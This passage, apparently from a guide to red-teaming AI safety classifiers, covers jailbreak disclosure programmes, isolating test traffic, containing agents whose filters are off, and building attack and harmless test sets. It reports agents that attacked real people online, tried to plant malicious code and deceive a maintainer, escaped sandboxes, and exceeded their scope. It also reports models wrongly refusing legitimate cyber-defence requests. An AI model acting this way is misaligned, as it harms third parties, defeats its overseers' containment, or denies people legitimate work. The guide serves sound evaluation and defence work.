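Many independent testers have no contact at the developer who could arrange an exemption. Anthropic's researcher programme gives successful applicants free use of its standard models, normally $1,000 worth, but does not exempt them from its policy or from enforcement. The company offers two other routes for jailbreak research. Testers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process, after which the company labels their account. Others can apply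 to its bug bounty.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to a copy of the service that runs its most advanced live model with the same classifiers. They may use it only for authorised red-teaming, and the programme focuses on universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI runs a similar private programme for biological risks, starting with GPT-5.6. Both programmes suit a tester looking for one serious weakness better than one measuring attack success rates across many kinds of harm.

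Anthropic also has verification programmes for people who do legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences. Successful applicants may get adjusted safeguards that block less of that work. The adjustment does not give them permission to jailbreak the model, and results from such an account do not describe the filters that the public faces.

A tester might instead look for a safe harbour. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, uses the term for a clear statement that an organisation authorises good-faith security research and will not take legal action over it. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department also said in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime law. HackerOne (2026) has since announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which organisations can use to authorise AI testing.

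A safe harbour that promises not to sue testers doesn't necessarily keep their accounts open. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre complained that the implied threat of a ban discourages independent safety research. A safe harbour may also not cover jailbreaks. Under the terms of its public bug bounty, Anthropic generally presumes good faith from researchers who follow the rules, but jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. The company gives an email address for reporting them, but doesn't clearly protect the testing needed to find them. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin.

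Reporting a jailbreak can be difficult. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in October 2025. He sent evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports or cover biological or chemical weapons.

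The UK government has encouraged developers to set up schemes of this kind. The AI Security Institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on guidance for adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies recommend a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. They warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. The guidance leaves open how public such programmes should be.

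### Why developers limit access and why testers object

Developers have reason to be cautious about giving testers this access. Testers could misuse it, and a leaked jailbreak could help attackers before the developer fixes the weakness. A developer also can't tell from a prompt who sent it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking penetration testing, the authorised hacking of computer systems, on Fable 5. The same actions may be legitimate or criminal depending on who performs them and with what permission, so the company expects to block them until it can better identify trustworthy users.

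A reported bypass can also have large consequences for the developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards. This helps explain why a developer would want to control such reports, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it also gives the developer a reason to play down their severity. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. He says developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix the problems.

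The testers' strongest complaint is about secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty may not disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. The risk of a leak justifies secrecy until the weakness is fixed, and perhaps for longer if the same attack works on other companies' models, but it does not justify keeping those companies uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping prompts and harmful outputs confidential but letting testers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let testers inform governments and other affected developers.

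Testers also object when developers grade jailbreaks by criteria that outsiders cannot see. Anthropic judges biological submissions with an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. For cyber jailbreaks, it has published a draft severity scale with four criteria: how far the jailbreak extends an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Under the draft, reviewers may raise the calculated severity but may not lower it.

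## Separating the test environment from the live service

A tester with permission to attack a system can use the live service or a separate copy. Attacking the live service gives realistic results but fills the developer's records with false signs of abuse. A separate copy avoids this, but if its classifier or threshold differs, the results may not apply to the live service. In either environment, if the model can act on other computers, a test with the classifier turned off can do real damage.

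### Keeping test traffic out of the developer's data

Suppose a live service handles 1 million requests a day and its classifiers flag 500 of them, or 0.05 percent. A tester sends 20,000 attack prompts in one day, and the classifiers flag 16,000. The day's flag rate rises to about 1.6 percent, more than thirty times the usual rate. Staff may investigate an attack wave that doesn't exist, or miss a real attacker among the test's flags. Any abuse statistics the developer publishes for that period will also be wrong.

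Test prompts sent to the live service can damage later versions of the classifier. A developer may use flagged traffic as examples of harmful prompts when training the next version. If test prompts are among them, the new version learns to recognise those particular prompts and does better on a repeat of the test than on new attacks. If the developer draws its harmless examples from unflagged traffic, test prompts that the classifier missed teach the new version to let similar attacks through.

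Test traffic can also move the threshold. Suppose the developer's software sets the threshold each day so that the classifier flags the highest-scoring 0.05 percent of requests, which is 510 requests on the day of the test. If the test prompts score higher than almost everything else, they make up nearly all of the 510. The threshold then rises, and real attacks that the classifier would have flagged the day before get through.

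Tagging prevents most of this. A tag is a label, stored with the request but outside the prompt, that identifies the test, the configuration and the individual prompt. The developer's server should add it to everything that comes from the test accounts, because a tester's script might leave it out. The model and the classifiers should not see the tag, since they might treat a prompt marked as a test differently. But the tag has to stay with the request everywhere else, including when the request is sent to a fallback model, and in every copy of the logs. If a program copies test prompts without their tags, those prompts can end up back in the training data.

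If test requests are tagged, the systems that count abuse, alert staff or collect training examples can leave them out. The developer should still monitor the tagged traffic separately and limit its volume, because someone who stole a test key could otherwise misuse the service unnoticed. In a test of account-level enforcement, the developer has to hide the tags from account reviewers until the run ends and correct the statistics afterwards.

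Each configuration should have its own account and key, the credential that a customer's software sends to the API. With a shared key, a tester could accidentally run the filter-on prompts against a filter-off model, and the results would look like a serious failure of the filter. Separate keys also let the developer withdraw filter-off access as soon as that run ends, without interrupting the other runs.

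Test logs contain attacks that worked and, after log-only and filter-off runs, complete harmful responses. The logs belong in separate storage that only a few named people can read and that the classifier's training software can't reach. Separate storage also protects ordinary users by keeping their conversations away from testers, who have no reason to see them.

Harmful responses are dangerous to keep, so the tester should delete them once grading is finished and the tester and developer have settled any dispute about the grades. Prompt identifiers, flags, scores and version numbers are much less dangerous, and the tester should keep them for comparison with a later retest. The developer may hold its own copy of everything, so the retention rules should cover both parties.

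Full records of tests with agents are worth keeping for longer, with tightly restricted access. After Claude models reached real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic could check for others because it had kept the transcripts. It scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

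If test prompts get into the collected data, the developer can use the tags to find and remove them before the next training run. If a classifier has already trained on them, they can no longer serve as held-out data, and the tester has to replace them.

### Matching the live service

A test environment can resemble the live service and still give different results. The tester and developer should make the following items identical in both, or record every difference:

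| Item | How a difference could mislead |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model may refuse attacks that the live one answers |
| Version of every classifier | A retrained classifier may flag different prompts |
| Thresholds | A lower threshold flags more attacks and more legitimate requests |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) | Instructions to be cautious may cause refusals that live users would not get |
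| Conversation history, memory and files | A classifier that reads the whole exchange may flag a message that looks harmless alone |
| Tools, such as web search or running code | Without them, the test misses attacks hidden in retrieved text |
| Action taken on a flag | A copy that only logs flags delivers responses that the live service would block |

Recorded settings may not be the ones running, so the tester also needs a parity check, which involves sending the same short list of prompts to both environments just before and just after the test. Half of the prompts should be harmless, and half should be prompts the live service is known to flag. If the tester can see scores, the list should include prompts that score close to the threshold, because almost any version of a classifier will flag the most obviously harmful ones. No prompt on the list should come from the main test set, since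 the check would expose it to the live service.

The tester should compare flags, scores and actions but not the exact wording of the answers, which varies between runs. This variation also affects output classifiers, because they score the answers. To compare two output classifiers fairly, the developer can give both the same saved answers.

A short list can miss small differences. If the two environments treat a share d of such prompts differently, a check with n randomly chosen prompts finds at least one difference with probability

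1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

With 100 prompts, the chance is about 87 percent if d is 2 percent, and about 63 percent if d is 1 percent. A perfect match therefore makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. It is also weak evidence about long conversations if every prompt is a single message.

The type of mismatch helps identify the cause. If only the live service blocks a prompt, the test filter is weaker or missing, and the test will probably overstate the attack success rate. If only the test environment blocks a harmless prompt, the test will probably overstate the false positive rate. When both classifiers give the same score but only one environment blocks the prompt, the threshold or the action differs.

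If the test environment and the live service differ before the test, the developer can fix the mismatch. If they match before the test but not after it, at least one of them changed in between. If the live service changed, the results apply to an earlier version of the product. A change in the test environment is worse, because the results mix two versions, and the tester has to separate them by date or repeat the runs. Both environments may also have changed in the same way and still match, so the tester should compare each one with its own earlier results. In a test lasting weeks, a daily check narrows down the date of any change.

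A mismatch found after a test may change what the result shows without making it worthless. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test how well models can hack. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of its research systems in every completed run. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI therefore describes the models as having started from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is still evidence of what the models can do once they have access to a network, but not of whether they could break in from outside. AISI plans to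 test both starting points in the next version.

Some differences between the test environment and the live service are deliberate. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards running. A test with the filters off does not need to match the live service in every respect, but its report has to name the differences.

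### Containing agents when the filters are off

When a tester turns off a chatbot's filters, the main danger is harmful text, which the tester can store securely. An agent can also run code, log in to other computers and send messages. Its classifiers are one of the barriers that keep those actions from affecting the outside world, so a tester who turns them off has to replace them with other barriers.

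In July 2026, AISI found that its barriers were too weak. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. The researchers made 122 runs with seven models. They had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

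In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI later notified GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left there. It also contacted other people affected and planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI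 models.

The agents used the internet access that AISI had given them. None broke out of the sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. An error in some task prompts made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope, which may have led the agents to try other approaches. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people because it assumed that models with safety training did not need that instruction.

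AISI had turned the classifiers off, so the incident doesn't show how many of the 19 actions they would have stopped. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 percent), but these rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them. Resetting the test machines between runs would not have removed that material.

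### Changes after the incident

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most evaluations. It described this as the first phase of the work. The changes were:

- **Tighter control of internet access.** AISI had said that researchers would now have to justify giving agents access, which had previously been the default for its cyber ranges.
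- **Monitoring during the run.** The purpose is to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.
- **Different test design.** Evaluators should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, limit in advance what it could do, and check that each task has a solution within its scope.

The institute stated the principle more strongly in a post three weeks later (AISI, 2026), saying that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The July runs had partly depended on the models behaving well.

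Anthropic now requires outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to keep the models on isolated systems with no internet access by default, check the security of those systems beforehand and watch the models throughout, as Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. Anthropic has also built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

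A classifier of this kind can keep running during a filter-off run because it belongs to the test environment, not the system under test. But if it ends a run early, the tester should record the run as halted, because counting the run as a failed attack would make the model look safer than it is.

On 12 November 2026, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance on testing models and agents for cybersecurity work, especially when they can run code or use networks and credentials, or when testers have reduced or turned off the model's safeguards. The guidance advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also advises them to limit the agent's permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and use the lessons of earlier incidents to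 improve later tests.

The guidance also cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Many of those safeguards are missing in a filter-off run, and AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that telling an agent to stay within its scope may not be enough.

### Live, isolated and simulated networks

A live network is the most realistic test setting because it gives agents the same websites, software and people that a real attacker would find, but a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part. If agents need the internet only to download tools, the tester can supply those tools in advance and leave the connection off.

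AISI ran Zero Energy on an isolated network, where real software runs on machines with no route to the internet. The software responds as it would in a company, so an agent that breaks into a machine has overcome real defences. But Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services or real users, and it had no security team to respond to an attack, as Help Net Security notes. An agent's success there is evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that the agent would succeed against a company whose staff are watching for attacks.

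The isolation may also be less complete than the tester believes. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected it to the real internet. A similar error affected tests of an OpenAI model by Irregular, an outside testing company. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that a fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. Testers can reduce this risk by using names reserved for testing, such as those ending in ".test". They should also try to reach outside addresses from within the test network before running any agent there.

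Even a correctly configured network usually keeps a few connections. After OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI reduced its connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its own agents look for weaknesses in these services and found them in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since repaired the flaws it found and tightened its network restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone and says it continues to have its strongest models attack its containment.

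Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, points out that removing every connection would require research teams to work at the data centres, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the cost. For an outside tester, the test network also needs at least one connection to the developer, unless the model runs on the tester's own machines. That connection should carry only requests to the model.

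TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with a stored copy of the web. Testers could use the same method to let an agent search and read pages without affecting anyone. A stored copy would not help with tasks that need a live website to respond, for example by creating an account.

A fully simulated environment also replaces the outside world, including the websites and people that an agent might target. AISI used one to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from a smaller set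 of tests, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks even after AISI tightened the instructions to restrict it to a list of local systems. Because every target was simulated, AISI could study this behaviour without endangering anyone.

Testing in a simulation leaves it uncertain how the model would behave elsewhere. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, so the 29.2 percent rate probably depends partly on how AISI designed the simulated supervisor.

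In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation because the model's reasoning mentions that the targets are not real. They rebuilt the July incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often described its targets as simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It had done the same in the original incident, when the people were real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

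These findings support the researchers' recommendation to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to recognise the simulation. They do not show how often the same model would attack on a live network. Making the simulation more convincing may help, but testers can't count on the model failing to recognise it. AISI reports that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, placed in a sandbox, identified the institute by name despite countermeasures.

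A simulation is usually the best place to start a filter-off test of an agent, provided that it runs on an isolated network in case the agent finds a way out. The Astra figure describes the model without its classifiers, while OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks. Repeating the simulation with the classifiers in log-only mode would show how often they flag an attack before the agent completes it, a comparison that would be too dangerous on a live network. An isolated network of real machines is worthwhile when the result depends on how real software responds. A live network is hard to justify for a filter-off run unless the tester can restrict the agent to systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

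## Building the attack and legitimate test sets

A filter that blocked every request would stop every attack, so a tester who uses only attack prompts can't distinguish it from a good filter. The tester also needs legitimate requests to measure how often the filter wrongly blocks ordinary users. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a detector from the company Deepset that caught 99.8 percent of plain harmful requests but also flagged 82.4 percent of harmless prompts.

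### Writing the attack set

Before writing any prompts, the tester should have a written policy that lists what the system must not help with and a threat model that describes the attackers the test should represent, including their skills, their access and how long they will keep trying. For each rule in the policy, the tester then writes several requests that break it and pairs each with an allowed request on the same topic.

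Xin and colleagues built their 417 pairs this way, in ten categories that violate OpenAI's usage policy. One pair contrasts a tutorial on making a bomb with one on how bomb technology has developed in recent decades. They also removed requests that overlapped in meaning, since five versions of one request would count five times in the results. A tester working on another company's product should use that company's policy, because a request that one developer forbids may be acceptable to another. Two people should label each request independently, and if they can't agree on one, the rule is probably unclear.

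The tester then disguises each harmful request with the kinds of attack in the threat model and keeps the plain version, as the MLCommons benchmark also does. Matched versions let the tester measure how much the disguise lowers the detection rate. In Fomin's results, Llama Guard caught 97.4 percent of plain harmful requests but only 28.9 percent of jailbreaks. The two groups contained different requests, so the figures don't show how much of the drop the disguises caused.

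Matched versions also show changes that don't appear in the overall rates. Suppose a filter flags 48 of 60 plain requests and 48 of the same 60 after disguise. The disguise may still have made the filter miss eight requests it had caught and catch eight it had missed.

### Harmless requests in the same disguises

The allowed requests should use the same disguises as the attacks. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) contains examples that vary the goal and the framing separately. One harmless goal, getting advice on protecting creative work from piracy, is framed both as a question for a film-script consultant and as part of a documentary drama. If a filter flags such prompts, it is reacting to the framing.

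The invented flag rates below show how to read the four groups together.

| Goal of the request | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90% | 85% |
| Harmless, same topic | 3% | 65% |

This filter flags 85 percent of disguised attacks, but it also flags 65 percent of harmless requests in the same disguises. Harmful content raises the flag rate by only 20 percentage points among disguised requests, compared with 87 among plain ones. An attacker who found a disguise the filter did not recognise might therefore get through easily.

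*CT0* (2026) reports results on WildJailbreak, a public set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts in jailbreak-like disguises. A language model acting as a judge caught 96.6 percent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14.3 percent of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold of a faster classifier raised its catch rate from 88.9 to 95.5 percent and its false-flag rate from 6.7 to 16.2 percent. The harmless set is small, so the judge's 14.3 percent represents only 30 wrongly flagged prompts. To attribute those flags to the disguises, a tester would also need the flag rate for the same harmless requests in plain form.

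A classifier is sometimes right to flag a harmless request disguised with a jailbreak. Some developers want their classifier to catch jailbreak attempts whatever the attacker asks for, and few ordinary users put a simple question inside an elaborate jailbreak. The policy should specify before the test whether these flags count as errors. Either way, the tester should report results on these prompts separately from the false positive rate for ordinary users.

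### Grouping prompts by kind of attack

A pass rate averaged over all attacks can be far from the rate for any one of them. Wang and colleagues tested nine attacks, which they sorted into manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit (the harmful intent is hidden) and multi-turn. Prompt Guard let through none of the prompts from two attacks and at least 94 percent of those from five. Its average pass rate was 59.7 percent with each attack weighted equally. It would be about 50 percent with each prompt weighted equally, because Prompt Guard caught every prompt from the attack with the most prompts.

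Changing the group sizes alone could therefore move the headline figure by ten points. Reporting each group separately avoids this. If a single figure is necessary, the tester should choose the weights in advance, preferably using evidence about which attacks the service faces.

### Training, threshold-setting and held-out sets

Prompts can serve three purposes, and each needs its own set. The training set teaches the classifier to separate harmful from harmless text. The threshold-setting set shows how many attacks and legitimate requests the classifier would flag at each threshold. The held-out set supplies the final result, so nobody should use it for training or for setting the threshold. An outside tester usually doesn't train the classifier, but still needs to know what the developer trained it on.

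Dividing the prompts at random defeats the purpose if many of them are near-copies. Suppose a tester writes each harmful request in eight disguises and randomly puts 80 percent of all the prompts into training. For any held-out prompt, the chance that at least one of its seven sister prompts went into training is

1 − 0.2⁷,

or more than 99.99 percent. The classifier has then already seen almost every request in the held-out set. All versions of a request, including its harmless counterpart, should stay together.

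Prompts from the same source also resemble one another in format and style. Fomin measured how this affects test results, using activation probes as the classifiers and 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. He calculated the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, that chance was 99.6 percent when he split the prompts at random between training and testing, but 91.2 percent when he tested the probe on whole datasets that it had not seen in training. Three other models showed drops of 8 to 16.5 points.

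The official test portions of the datasets came from the same sources as the training prompts, so they did not show how accurate the probe would be on prompts from new sources. On one dataset, the probe was right 94.5 percent of the time on the official test portion but 69.1 percent of the time when Fomin kept the whole dataset out of training. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 96.7 percent, so it is hard to predict how much an official test portion will overstate accuracy.

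This is probably because the probes partly learned to recognise the sources. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a prompt's source often revealed the correct label, and a separate classifier could identify the source of 89 percent of prompts from the model's internal states. But the cause isn't settled. Removing the source-specific features that Fomin identified barely changed the result, and some datasets may define an attack differently.

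Holding out one source at a time may still make the test too easy if another source contains the same kind of prompt. When Fomin held out both collections of plain harmful requests together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, the further drop was only about one percentage point.

To test new requests and new kinds of attack together, the tester has to split the prompts by both request and kind of attack. Combining each of 50 harmful requests with each of 10 kinds of attack gives 500 prompts. If training and threshold-setting use 30 of the requests and 6 of the kinds, they take 180 prompts, and the strictest held-out set has the 80 prompts that combine the other 20 requests with the other 4 kinds. In the remaining 240, only the request or only the kind of attack is new. These prompts should not go into the main result,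 but they can show whether new requests or new kinds of attack are harder for the classifiers.

Strictly separating training and test data can leave few attack prompts for testing. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) removed duplicates within and between datasets, then used 18 datasets for training and held out nine others completely. The nine held-out datasets contained 10,327 harmless prompts but only 376 malicious ones.

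### Checking for leaked public prompts

Public benchmark prompts are convenient, but the developer may have trained the classifier on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. For one of IBM's models, the gap was only 6.5 points.

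Young suggests that leaked training data may explain such gaps, but the comparison can't establish this. The new prompts were of a different kind, with many presenting harmful requests as business or research tasks. The public group also included about 500 harmless prompts, while the new group had 10, according to the paper's diagram of the data. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore be right on about 38 percent of the public prompts and 7 percent of the new ones, a gap of 31 points without any leakage.

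*GuardNet* (2026) reports a second apparent case of leakage. A detector from the company Protect AI got a perfect score on a test that overlapped with public data, then caught none of the harmful prompts in a different set. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have failed because the second set contained a kind of prompt it wasn't designed to catch. It is designed for prompt injection, and Fomin found that what appears to be the same detector caught every attempt to extract a hidden password but missed all plain harmful requests.

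The most direct check is for the developer to search the classifier's training data for test items. *IronLLM* (2026) describes such a search for a general-purpose model. The model's developers looked for shared word sequences and passages with similar meaning, then removed the matching test items. Most scores on the cleaned tests were within 2.5 points of the originals. For a safety classifier, the search should cover harmless prompts too. Fomin found that 10.5 percent of the prompts in his collection were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless.

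A tester who can't see the training data can take a sample of public prompts and write a new one to match each in topic, kind of attack and difficulty. If the filter does much better on the public versions, it is reasonable to suspect leakage. The tester can avoid the flaws in Young's comparison by keeping the proportion of harmless prompts the same in both sets and having someone who doesn't know which versions are new judge whether they are equally difficult.

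Other checks from outside are weaker. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hides parts of test questions and measures how often a model can guess them, assuming that a model that has memorised a question can fill in words it couldn't work out from the meaning alone. This doesn't suit a classifier that returns only a score. Even for models that write text, a clean result may be weak evidence that test items haven't leaked. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), further training hid the signs of leaked items, and one detection method's score fell from 57.5 to 52.9, where 50 is chance.

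The safest held-out prompts are new ones that the tester has never published or sent to the live service. Public prompts are still useful for comparing the classifiers with other filters if the tester reports those results separately.

### Three kinds of legitimate request

Sampled live traffic is the best evidence of how often a filter disturbs real users. The sample has to include requests that the filter blocked, or it will leave out the mistakes the tester wants to count. Someone also has to read the flagged requests, because some will be real attacks. Usually only the developer can draw such a sample, and the developer has to protect users' privacy when doing so. The sample may still miss people who stopped asking because the filter kept blocking their work.

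Ordinary instructions, such as the 805 from AlpacaEval that Wang and colleagues used, are easy to share and reuse. But they are also easy for most filters to classify, and they may not resemble what a product receives. Fomin's probe flagged 0.4 percent of one set of everyday instructions but 17.4 percent of a collection of office emails. If the system reads emails or files, the legitimate set should include them.

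Legitimate requests that resemble attacks are rare in most traffic but important to the people who make them. Xin and colleagues' harmless counterparts to harmful requests are examples. Llama Guard flagged 6 percent of them, and OpenAI's o3 model, which they used as a filter, flagged 14 percent. The wrongly flagged requests included a poem about the Holocaust and a question about the history of animal torture. Researchers wrote these requests to test whether a filter can separate a topic from a harmful purpose, but requests from people doing real work are harder to collect.

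### The Scale study of cyber defenders

Researchers at Scale AI collected requests of that kind from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations with three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers treated every request as legitimate because it came from a defender in an authorised competition.

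The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 percent. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. Refusals were most common for securing system settings (43.8 percent), followed by malware analysis (34.3 percent), vulnerability assessment (22.7 percent) and incident response (18.9 percent). The models refused no requests for log analysis.

The researchers also searched the requests for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5 percent of requests with at least one of these words and 11.2 percent of the rest. Those rates imply that only about 120 requests contained the words and that they accounted for about 37 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had other causes. The words and any mention of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the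 whole prompt's meaning predicted them well. A summary by Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, blames surface vocabulary more than these results support. A tester who only added alarming words to easy questions would miss most of the problem.

Saying that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers removed those mentions but kept the tasks the same, the rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. This is better evidence that wording affects refusals than the comparison of the 11 attack words, which used different requests. Those containing "exploit" may have asked for riskier things.

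The refusal rates are probably too high, because the software that counted refusals by looking for typical phrases also counted vague answers as refusals. In a check of 200 responses, it labelled 50 percent as refusals, while human readers labelled 35 percent. That sample had far more refusals than the full data, so it can't be used to correct the 12.2 percent figure.

Some of the requests may also be less clearly legitimate than the setting suggests. One student asked for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, and an attacker could use the same tool. A developer whose policy blocks such tools would count the refusal of this request as correct.

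The study measured refusals by the models, not flags from a separate safety classifier, so its rates can't serve as a classifier's false positive rates. Similar requests would still make a good test of a classifier. In a log-only run, the tester could count the classifier's flags and the model's refusals separately and check whether they occur on the same requests.

### A modest test with 1,200 prompts

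A held-out set for a general chatbot whose policy covers six areas of harm could start with ten harmful requests in each area and a harmless counterpart to each request.

| Group | Prompts | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain | 60 | Gives a baseline for measuring the effect of each disguise |
| The same requests in four kinds of attack | 240 | Gives a separate detection rate and attack success rate for each kind |
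| Harmless counterparts, plain | 60 | Shows whether the filter flags the topic |
| Harmless counterparts in the same four disguises | 240 | Shows whether the filter flags the form |
| Sampled live traffic | 300 | Shows how the filter treats typical use |
| Ordinary instructions and documents | 100 | Allows comparison with other filters and with later tests |
| Work requests that resemble attacks | 200 | Covers 100 tasks, each with and without a statement of authorisation |

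The 300 attack prompts come from 60 harmful requests, so they provide less information than 300 unrelated prompts would. Within one kind of attack, a single prompt changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points, so the test can reveal large differences between attacks but not small ones. The 300 live requests are far too few to measure a false positive rate near 0.05 percent.

The tester should report a separate rate for each legitimate group. If the filter flags 1 of the live requests, 2 of the ordinary instructions and 60 of the work requests, their combined rate is 10.5 percent. That is about thirty times the rate for live traffic and a third of the rate for the work requests.

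A tester who also chooses the threshold needs another set for that, with different requests and sources, and at least two of the four kinds of attack should appear only in the held-out set. A tester who can manage only half as many prompts should use five harmful requests per area instead of ten and halve the other groups. Dropping the disguised harmless requests would save 240 prompts, but the tester could then no longer tell whether a high detection rate depends on what the attacker asks for or only on how the attacker asks.

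## Setting the threshold and fixing it before the test

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate requests. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

### How the threshold trades one error for another

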